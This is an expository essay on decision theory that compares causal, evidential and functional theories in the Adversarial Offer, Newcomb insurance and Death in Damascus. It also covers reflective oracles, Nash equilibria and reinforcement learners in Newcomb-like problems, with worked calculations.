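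CDT's advice in Newcomb's problem also changes over time, but causal theorists can point out that the agent can no longer influence the box's contents once the predictor has examined him. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in their example the prediction has already been made on Monday, so nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer's view of the purchase changes only because it has become his present choice.

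On Tuesday he could instead follow the plan CDT would have selected on Monday. He would then never pay the $0.20, since refusing both offers would certainly leave him 20 cents better off. But he might still plan to buy a box, and the rule gives odd results in other problems. Suppose he decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines him on Friday, and he faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. The best plan on Thursday includes one-boxing. If he had no decision to make about the peppermint, his first decision would come on Saturday, after the prediction, and he would take both boxes.

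If the agent makes a mistake, it is buying a box on Tuesday, not paying on Monday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who follows EDT on Monday, but knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay.

### A buyer who tosses a coin

Now suppose that the buyer can toss a fair coin that the seller cannot foresee, and let it choose between B1 and B2. If the seller expected him to take one of the boxes, the coin picks the full one half the time, and he gains

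0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

on average. If she expected him to buy nothing, he gains $2.

CDT permits the buyer to toss the coin but never requires it. The expected value of tossing it is the average of the two boxes' expected values, which cannot exceed that of the better box. Even when the boxes look equally good, he may choose between them alphabetically, which the seller can predict. A theory that accepts only ratifiable choices requires the coin, because taking each box with probability 1/2 is the only ratifiable option.

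It need not be the best policy, however. Suppose the seller knows the buyer's probabilities and draws her prediction from them by lot, as under the matching rule. If he buys with probability y, divided equally between the boxes, his expected gain is

y × (3 × (1 − y/2) − 1) = 2y − 1.5y².

The buyer's expected gain is highest at y = 2/3, where he declines a third of the time and gains $0.67 on average. Because he sometimes declines, the seller sometimes fills both boxes, which helps him when he does buy. Agents who use EDT or FDT take this effect into account when choosing y. A causal decision theorist ignores it, so he always buys and gains $0.50 on average.

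The seller can respond to the coin with the penalty rule, leaving both boxes empty if she expects the buyer to randomise. Anyone who then buys by coin toss loses his dollar. But the penalty also weakens the argument that a causal theorist must buy, because that argument relied on his knowing that at least one box was full. Let m be his probability that she expected him to randomise. The better box may now look worth only 1.5 × (1 − m) dollars, which is less than its price when m exceeds 1/3. He may then decline, but declining is not ratifiable either, because if he were sure he would buy nothing, he would expect both boxes to be full.

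Oesterheld and Conitzer close this gap by having the seller empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so CDT advises against it. He picks a box without the coin and loses $0.25 on average, as before. They see no reason to think that noticing a coin toss is less realistic than predicting a choice. This version also avoids the complaint that it is arbitrary to punish someone for how he is expected to choose, since the seller reacts to what she sees him do.

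A causal theorist can also decline without tossing a coin if he gives up ordinary expected utility. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a buyer who considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by its lowest expected value across them. If one set makes B1 empty with probability 0.75 and another does the same for B2, he values each purchase at −$0.25 and buys neither box. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is better under every set. Solomon (2025) argues in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated* that a risk-averse causal theorist can choose the safe option in similar cases devised by Spencer and Wells.

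Risk aversion protects the buyer only against a moderately accurate seller. If he thinks each box is equally likely to be full, he stands to win $2 or lose $1, so he declines if he weighs losses more than twice as heavily as gains. But a seller with 99% accuracy can profit while offering any prize below $100. To decline a prize just under $100, he would have to weigh losses almost 99 times as heavily as gains. The pessimistic rule still protects him if he considers probabilities as high as 0.99 that a box is empty.

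### Can the buyer stay undecided?

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, objects that Oesterheld and Conitzer let the buyer act on the beliefs he had before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a form of CDT in which an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice. The buyer cannot rationally settle on B1, since he would then expect the money to be in B2. He cannot rationally settle on B2 or on declining either, so he should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how this indecision ends, the buyer makes a profit on average and has no reason to pay the $0.20. Schwarz adds that the buyer then does better than followers of EDT, who buy nothing.

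This gives the buyer the unpredictable coin that the original problem withholds. If the seller foresees the outcome of his indecision with probability R, staying undecided between the boxes is worth

3 × (1 − R) − 1 = 2 − 3R

dollars. This is positive only when R is below 2/3, and paying $0.20 to avoid the sale is better once R exceeds 0.733. At the stated accuracy of 0.75, the buyer loses. The comparison with EDT is also uneven, because an evidential theorist who could leave the choice to an unforeseeable whim would value that at $0.50 and do it.

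Schwarz also considers a seller who can foresee how the indecision ends. Then no choice or state of indecision is stable. He thinks that buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, but he does not derive this from CDT. The rule that selected Ahmed's coin ranks each state by what the agent expects once in it. That rule would select buying nothing here, but its ranking is again EDT's comparison.

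Alternatively, Schwarz says, the norms of rationality may neither permit nor forbid any option here. The buyer should then pay on Monday if he expects to buy a box on Tuesday, and Schwarz sees little wrong with that. So he and his opponents agree about Monday, and the earlier chance to opt out adds less than it seems to. They disagree about the single offer, where Schwarz's theory neither recommends nor condemns a loss. Joyce's version of CDT is more open to the objection, because it allows the buyer to take either box once his beliefs have reached equilibrium and each looks worth $0.50.

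Silence does not help in a case of Gallow's that Schwarz finds more puzzling. An agent takes one of three boxes, A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor has put $0 in the box it expects the agent to end up with, $100 in the one after it and −$100 in the remaining one. If the agent holds A and expects to keep it, she believes that B contains $100, so swapping would gain her $40. If she expects to swap, she believes that A contains −$100 and B nothing, so swapping is again $40 better. She should therefore pay according to CDT, and she loses $60 on average, while an evidential theorist keeps her box and breaks even. Schwarz gives the two-boxers' reply that the set-up gives causal theorists worse boxes. That reply fits Gallow's case better than the Adversarial Offer, because in Gallow's case swapping is better whichever of the two acts the predictor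 foresaw.

### Newcomb insurance

Two-boxers often tell a one-boxer that she could have won $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) makes the same complaint against CDT, using a problem called Newcomb insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. After choosing, but before opening the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the predictor's accuracy R is 0.75, and we can suppose that R is 0.8.

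| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An evidential theorist takes one box and bets "right", which is worth 0.8 × $125 − 0.2 × $75 = $85. An FDT agent does the same if the prediction depends on her decision procedure.

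A causal theorist who decides one step at a time also ends up betting "right", because by then she is 80% confident that the prediction was correct. Knowing this in advance, she takes one box if she thinks it more likely than not that the predictor expected one-boxing, and both boxes otherwise. Either way, she would have got $50 more, whatever the predictor did, by making the other choice of boxes and betting "wrong". Ahmed accepts that EDT is open to the same complaint, and concludes that the complaint cannot count in favour of CDT.

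Schwarz replies in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* that the complaint is fair only for options the agent controls now. On this view, her later bet is like another person's act, and two people who both defect in a prisoner's dilemma could also have done better together. The reply is consistent, but it makes CDT's advice depend on whether she makes the two choices together or one after the other. If she made them together, CDT would rule out the plan she in fact carries out, even though she learns nothing between the steps.

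Schwarz finds three equilibria at the first step when the predictor is nearly infallible. The agent can be sure of one-boxing, which is worth about $125, sure of two-boxing, worth $25, or evenly undecided, worth $75. Schwarz favours a rule that selects the best equilibrium, so the agent takes one box and bets "right", as EDT recommends.

The same rule protects her from a sure loss in another of Ahmed's cases, which Schwarz examines in *A dutch book against CDT? (EDC, ch.8)*. Pressing a button costs $1 if the predictor expected it and pays $1 if not. The agent can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 if it was and losing $1.50 if it wasn't. Pressing and betting always loses $0.50. A causal theorist who starts out expecting to press may press and bet, but the best equilibrium is not to press and to win the bet. The rule cannot help the buyer in the Adversarial Offer if the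 seller foresees how the buyer's indecision ends, because the buyer then has no equilibrium to select.

### Does Newcomb insurance need a simulation?

Neal argues that nobody could stage Newcomb insurance without simulating the participants' thoughts. His argument concerns causal theorists who choose a whole plan and therefore consider only the two plans that bet "wrong". Let q be such an agent's probability that the predictor expected one-boxing. Taking one box is worth $75, and taking both is worth

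175q − 25(1 − q) = 200q − 25

dollars. The two are equal at q = 1/2, and as in Death in Damascus, leaning towards either option makes the other look better. Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2", a button that switches it, and a hidden timer that eventually makes the displayed choice final. She keeps pressing the button, so her final choice seems random to her. If it is also independent of the prediction, then at q = 1/2 the prediction is right exactly half the time, whereas the problem requires an accuracy above 0.75. To do better, the predictor would have to foresee each press, which might depend on thoughts of dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal thinks that only a detailed simulation could manage this.

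The argument does not apply to causal theorists who decide one step at a time. Neal grants that their choice appears stable, but doubts that their initial beliefs about the prediction should determine it. Schwarz's rule avoids this objection because it selects one-boxing whatever the agent initially believed.

The problem does not need an accuracy of 0.75 either. Suppose the bets are fair at some other accuracy t, so that a bet on "right" wins 100(1 − t) dollars or loses 100t. The plans that bet "right" are then worse by 200t − 100 dollars in both columns, so the puzzle remains for any t above 1/2. For example, let t = 0.51, and suppose a trait that only the predictor can measure makes half of the waverers finish on "1" 52% of the time and the other half 48% of the time. The predictor expects the first half to one-box and the second half to two-box, and it is right about 52% of one-boxers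 and 52% of two-boxers. A participant who does not know her group gains $1 on average by betting "right", because her choice is not independent of the prediction, even though it seems random to her.

She could learn her group by noting how long the display shows "1", but such a small difference would be hard to notice. With Ahmed's stakes, the groups would have to lean more than 75% one way, which she would soon notice. Neal's claim is therefore plausible for Ahmed's stakes and for people who waver, but not for every problem of this form. A similarly small lean would be enough for the seller in the Adversarial Offer, who could profit at 52% accuracy by putting $2.05 in the boxes.

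Neal also claims that if the predictor does simulate the agent, CDT leads to a sensible decision. Suppose the agent thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated, and is sure that her counterpart will take one box and bet "right". Doing the same is worth $125. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would pay $175 if she is real. If she is the simulation, the real agent would find the box empty and lose the bet, for a total of −$75. The average is only $50. Of the four plans, only taking one box and betting "right" is ratifiable, and no plan can be worth more than $125 when the transparent box is empty. Neal doubts that anyone could accurately simulate a person who keeps wavering, but an agent who accepts this solution no longer wavers.

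The solution does require her to take the simulation seriously. If w is her probability of being the simulation, the plan remains ratifiable only if

175(1 − w) − 75w < 125, so w > 1/5.

A causal theorist with w = 0.1 would take one box in the original problem, where any w above 1/1001 is enough, but would still waver here.

Putting $40 in the transparent box creates another difficulty, because Neal's equations then also have a stable mixed equilibrium, in which the agent always bets "wrong" and takes one box with probability 0.65. This equilibrium is worth $99.50, compared with $125 for taking one box and betting "right". Neal follows Arntzenius in choosing the equilibrium with the higher expected utility. Without this rule, a causal theorist whose deliberation begins near the mixed equilibrium would stay there.

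## When predictor and agent can each compute the other

In the simulation cases, the predictor runs the agent but the agent cannot run the predictor. If both are programs and each has the other's code, the agent can run the predictor too and then do the opposite of what it forecasts.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose the predictor is a program P that takes an agent's code as input and outputs either "one-boxing" or "two-boxing". The agent is a program A that contains P and a copy of her own code. She runs P on A. If the output is "one-boxing", she takes both boxes, and if it is "two-boxing", she takes only the opaque box. Any output P gives about her is therefore wrong. Logicians call this a diagonal argument, and it works against every predictor whose program the agent can run to the end. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that two programs can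 have each other's code, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene.

P can avoid a mistake only by giving no output. If P forecasts by running A, it gives no output, because A begins by running P, which runs A again, and neither program ever finishes.

The argument does not apply to a predictor that keeps its code secret, measures something the agent cannot reproduce, or computes for longer than she can. Extra computing power helps the predictor only if the agent lacks it. A hypothetical machine that could tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop could also predict ordinary programs, but as Fallenstein and colleagues note, it could not in general predict other machines with the same ability.

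In Newcomb's problem, an agent who runs P learns as much as she would from transparent boxes. The contrary agent is then a rebel, and the three theories give the same verdicts as in the transparent case. An FDT agent also has a reason not to run P. If she takes one box without running it, a predictor that simulates her will finish its simulation and fill the box.

According to all three theories, a traveller in Death in Damascus who can run Death's program should run it and go to the city it does not predict. Death therefore cannot reliably predict her choice.

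### An oracle that may answer at random

In computability theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that programs can query for answers they could not compute alone. Fallenstein and colleagues define a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may query the same oracle. Each program can toss coins and outputs either 1 or 0. A query names a program and a threshold t, and the oracle follows three rules.

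- If the program outputs 1 with a probability above t, the oracle answers "yes".
- If the probability is below t, it answers "no".
- If the probability is exactly t, it may answer at random, with any odds.

Output 1 stands for one-boxing. A contrary agent queries the oracle about her own program with t = 1/2, then two-boxes on "yes" and one-boxes on "no". If her probability of one-boxing were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer "yes" and she would never one-box. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer "no" and she would always one-box. Both cases are contradictory, so her probability of one-boxing must be exactly 1/2, and the oracle must answer her by a fair coin toss.

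The value 1/2 comes from the threshold she chose. If she uses t = 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that she one-boxes with probability 0.7 and that the oracle answers "yes" 30% of the time.

The oracle answers each query independently, even when two queries are identical. Suppose the predictor also queries the oracle about her with t = 1/2 and fills the box if the answer is "yes". The answer the predictor receives agrees with her act only half the time, and she averages $500,500, as she would with a fair coin under the matching rule. If both received the same answer, she would know the predictor's answer and could always act to make it wrong.

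A program can use the oracle to estimate another program's probability to any desired precision. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which is to query a threshold in the middle of the possible range, discard half of the range and repeat. But the oracle may answer at random when the threshold equals the probability, so no program can confirm an exact value. This rules out the earlier agent whose response jumps as the forecast passes 0.5, since she would need to distinguish 0.5 from every number just above it.

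The existence proof uses an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem. It considers lists that give the oracle's chance of answering "yes" to every query and every program's chance of outputting 1. Each list determines a set of permitted new lists, in which each program's chance must equal the average of its chances after its next step and each answer must follow the three rules. The third rule permits every chance from 0 to 1 at the threshold, which fills the jump between "no" and "yes". The theorem guarantees that some list belongs to its own permitted set, and that list describes a reflective oracle.

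No ordinary program can act as a reflective oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) showed that a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually settle on the right values. Nobody can tell at any moment how close the guesses are.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that follow CDT. The agent has two acts, 1 and 0, with causal expected utilities U₁ and U₀ on a scale from 0 to 1. She writes a program that simulates the consequences of each act and outputs 1 with probability

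(U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2.

This is above 1/2 exactly when act 1 is better. She queries the oracle about the program with t = 1/2 and does act 1 if the answer is "yes". If the acts are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, and her choice is then random too.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. Let g and h be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player expects to win h dollars from heads and 1 − h from tails, so her program outputs 1 with probability h. The second player's program outputs 1 with probability 1 − g. If h were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads, so g would be 1. The second player would then always choose tails, so h would be 0, a contradiction. A value below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so h is 1/2. By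 the same argument, g is 1/2.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium of a game there is a reflective oracle that leads them to it. If a game has several equilibria, the choice of oracle determines which one the agents play, and their reasoning does not.

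The oracle doesn't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor queries the oracle about the agent's program with t = 1/2. When a causal theorist simulates one-boxing, she changes her own act but not the predictor's query, so one-boxing always yields $1,000 less than two-boxing. With dollars divided by 1,001,000 to fit the scale, her program outputs 1 with probability 0.4995. The oracle answers "no", so she takes both boxes. The predictor's query also returns "no", so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty.

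An FDT agent would replace the answer to the predictor's query along with her act. She would compare $1,000,000 with $1,000, her program would output 1 with probability 0.999, and she would one-box and find a full box. Both agents use a correct oracle consistently, but its answers cover only what a program does, not what would be true if the program did something else.

### The predictor as a player

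Wolpert and Benford describe conflicts like the one between A and P in general terms. In their extension of game theory, a player's strategy is a restriction on the joint probabilities of the prediction and the act. In an ordinary game, every combination of strategies leaves exactly one joint distribution. They call a game "over-played" if some combination leaves none, and "under-played" if some combination leaves more than one.

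A predictor that is always right and an agent who always does the opposite of the prediction are over-played, since no probabilities satisfy both restrictions. The same predictor and a conformist, who always does what was predicted, are under-played. The conformist could one-box with any probability, and the predictor would forecast one-boxing with the same probability.

In these terms, Newcomb's problem is over-played if it combines the one-boxer's game, in which the predictor sets its accuracy, with the two-boxer's game, in which the predictor sets only the chance that the opaque box is full. The conflict arises at almost any accuracy, so Wolpert and Benford regard accuracy as irrelevant to the paradox. They also consider an agent who can first choose which game to play. If the predictor in the one-boxer's game is perfect, she should choose the two-boxer's game only if its opaque box is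 full with a probability above 0.999.

Neal cites the philosopher David Lewis to support his reply that CDT is compatible with a skilful predictor. Lewis defined causal expected utility using the agent's unconditional probabilities for how outcomes depend on her acts. By that definition, a causal theorist uses the same probability q that the box is full for both acts, even if she believes that 90% of one-boxers find it full.

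According to Wolpert and Benford, the paradox is also unchanged if the predictor makes its "prediction" after the choice. The joint probabilities can be the same, but a causal decision theorist would choose differently, because her choice could then affect what is in the box.

Even a small chance of this is enough. Suppose the predictor fills the box or leaves it empty, and the agent then chooses. She thinks that with probability c the predictor can observe her choice and correct the contents before she opens the box. If the box is expected to hold x dollars at first, one-boxing is worth (1 − c)x + cM to her and two-boxing is worth (1 − c)x + K. A causal theorist therefore takes one box if

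c > K/M = 0.001.

At c = 0.002, one-boxing is worth $1,000 more than two-boxing, so someone who only slightly doubts that the contents are fixed can have a causal reason to one-box.

The predictor in this game can forecast the agent's choice without examining her. If the payoffs, the rules and c are common knowledge (both players know them, know that the other knows them, and so on), the predictor can solve the game and forecast the solution. It will then always be right about a causal theorist who cares only about expected money. If it doesn't know c and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, it can always forecast one-boxing and be right 99.9% of the time. But the game doesn't support one-boxing in the standard problem, where c is stipulated to be 0. The solution in that case is for the agent to take both boxes and for the predictor to leave the opaque one empty.

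Common knowledge is not always enough. Suppose the agent likes risk, her utility is the square of her winnings, and c is 0.001. If she thinks the box began empty, she takes one box for the small chance of M. If she thinks it began full, she takes both, because an extra $1,000 on top of M adds about 2,000 times as much utility as $1,000 on its own. She will therefore falsify any definite forecast she can work out, even without running anyone's program. She is indifferent only if she thinks the box was equally likely to begin full or empty.

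### Agents that learn from their winnings

An agent could also ignore theory and learn from repeated play. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on their policy as well as their acts. One example is a self-driving car that tries out careful and aggressive driving, choosing between them at random each day. Other drivers don't know which kind of day it is, so careful driving may come out best. But if the car always drives carefully and people learn this, they may cut in front of it, making careful driving much slower than the trial suggested.

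Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which keep an estimate of the average reward for each act, usually pick the act with the highest estimate, and occasionally try the others. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges and its estimates become accurate, the policy it converges to must be ratifiable. Otherwise, some other act would have a higher average reward under that policy, and the learner would discover this through its occasional trials and move towards that act.

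Their version of Newcomb's problem uses the matching rule. When a learner one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing pays pM on average and two-boxing pays pM + K. Near p = 1, the learner usually wins $1,000,000, but it gets $1,001,000 when it occasionally two-boxes, so it cannot settle on one-boxing. Near p = 0, one-boxing pays almost nothing, so two-boxing is stable and earns $1,000. The learner compares the two payoffs correctly each time, but it never sees from these comparisons that raising its probability of two-boxing makes the box more likely to be empty.

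A learner that stops exploring could do better. Bell and colleagues show that it need only satisfy a weaker condition, which requires all the acts it still takes to pay equally well. Any policy that always selects the same act, such as one-boxing, meets this condition. A learner that always one-boxes might therefore keep winning $1,000,000, because it no longer checks whether taking both boxes would pay more.

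The result also depends on what the predictor reads. Bell and colleagues note that if it foresees the act itself with a fixed accuracy, the problem is an ordinary learning problem. At R = 0.9, the average rewards approach the values that EDT gives the two acts, and the learner takes one box. This may explain why unmodified learners in an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), reached the choice with the highest expected utility in a version of Newcomb's problem. The same learning method can end in either choice, so neither outcome shows that the method embodies EDT or CDT.

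### Learners that never settle

A ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards change continuously with the policy, but a learner may be unable to stay there. In Death in Damascus with equal payoffs, the only ratifiable policy is to go to each city half of the time. A common kind of learner picks the act that looks best in all but a small, shrinking share of trials, so it never mixes evenly and never settles. It may still visit the cities equally often in the long run by spending long periods in each. This is much worse than mixing, because the learner almost always goes to the same city during each period, and Death, who reads its current policy, is almost always there.

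Another common kind, a softmax learner, picks better-looking acts more often but gives similar probabilities to acts with similar estimates. Bell and colleagues tested it on a version in which surviving is worth 10 in either city, and dying is worth 0 in Damascus but 5 in Aleppo. If a is the probability of going to Aleppo, the cities are equally good when

10a = 10 − 5a, so a = 2/3.

This is also the best policy here. In thousands of simulated runs, the learner reliably reached it as long as it reduced its experimentation slowly enough.

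Softmax learners can also fail to settle on a ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three acts in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each act with probability 1/3. A learner close to this policy tends to move away from it, and they prove that a softmax learner will almost surely never settle there.

They suspect that the same is true of a simpler game, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. In their simulations the learners kept switching between acts, but they have not proved that this continues forever. The only ratifiable policy is again the even mix, which earns (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 on average. Always playing rock would earn 0, since the opponent would always play rock too. The even mix is the worst policy available, because it makes draws as rare as possible and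 a decisive round has an average payoff of −4.5, so learners do no worse by failing to settle on it.

Bell and colleagues mention earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies. These learners usually end up with the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem is one-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes up the idea with an agent for simple Newcomb-like problems. The agent judges each policy by its lowest expected reward across a set of hypotheses, which can include ways the reward depends on the agent's policy.

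### Agents that predict themselves

Learning is harder when the other party is learning too. Suppose each of two players lists the strategies that the other might be following, gives each a probability, and works out a best response. If the first player's response is missing from the second player's list, the second may never learn to predict her. Adding it changes the second player's beliefs and so perhaps his own best response, which may now be missing from her list. The players need lists that already contain their best responses to beliefs about the strategies on those lists. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described this in 1993 as the problem of finding beliefs with a "grain of truth".

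Wyeth and colleagues solve the problem by listing every strategy that a program with access to a reflective oracle can compute. The list also includes the best responses to beliefs about the strategies on it. Players with such beliefs learn to predict each other, and if they repeat a known game forever, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, they can still approach one by repeatedly picking a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and acting on it.

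A Nash equilibrium takes the other players' strategies as given. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. A player then gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in a single round both players defect in equilibrium, even if they are copies of one program.

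Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, drop this separation. Their agent assigns probabilities to whole universes that include itself, so it predicts its own acts along with everything else. Its acts can then be evidence about similar agents, and it reasons as EDT recommends. If it thinks the other player will make the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 4(1 − s), so it cooperates if s is above 2/3.

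Meulemans and colleagues argue that such correlations follow from a preference for simple hypotheses. A universe with two similar agents takes less code to describe than one with two unrelated agents, so it has a higher prior probability. They prove that, under such a prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This may not be enough to justify one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because EDT favours one box only if the act changes the probability of a full box by more than 0.001. A causal theorist could also accept the correlation but deny that it is a reason to act.

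To make these predictions consistent, Meulemans and colleagues prove that a "reflective universal inductor" exists. This alternative to the reflective oracle can predict universes containing agents that use the same inductor. If an agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its forecasts of what actually happens become accurate, and its policy approaches the best response to its own beliefs. Guaranteeing that those beliefs also reflect how similar the agents are requires further conditions.

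The difference matters for acts the agent never tries. Suppose the agent always takes both boxes and believes that the opaque box would be empty even if it took only that box. It finds the opaque box empty every time, as it expected. The predictor would have filled the box for a one-boxer, but the agent never sees evidence against its belief.
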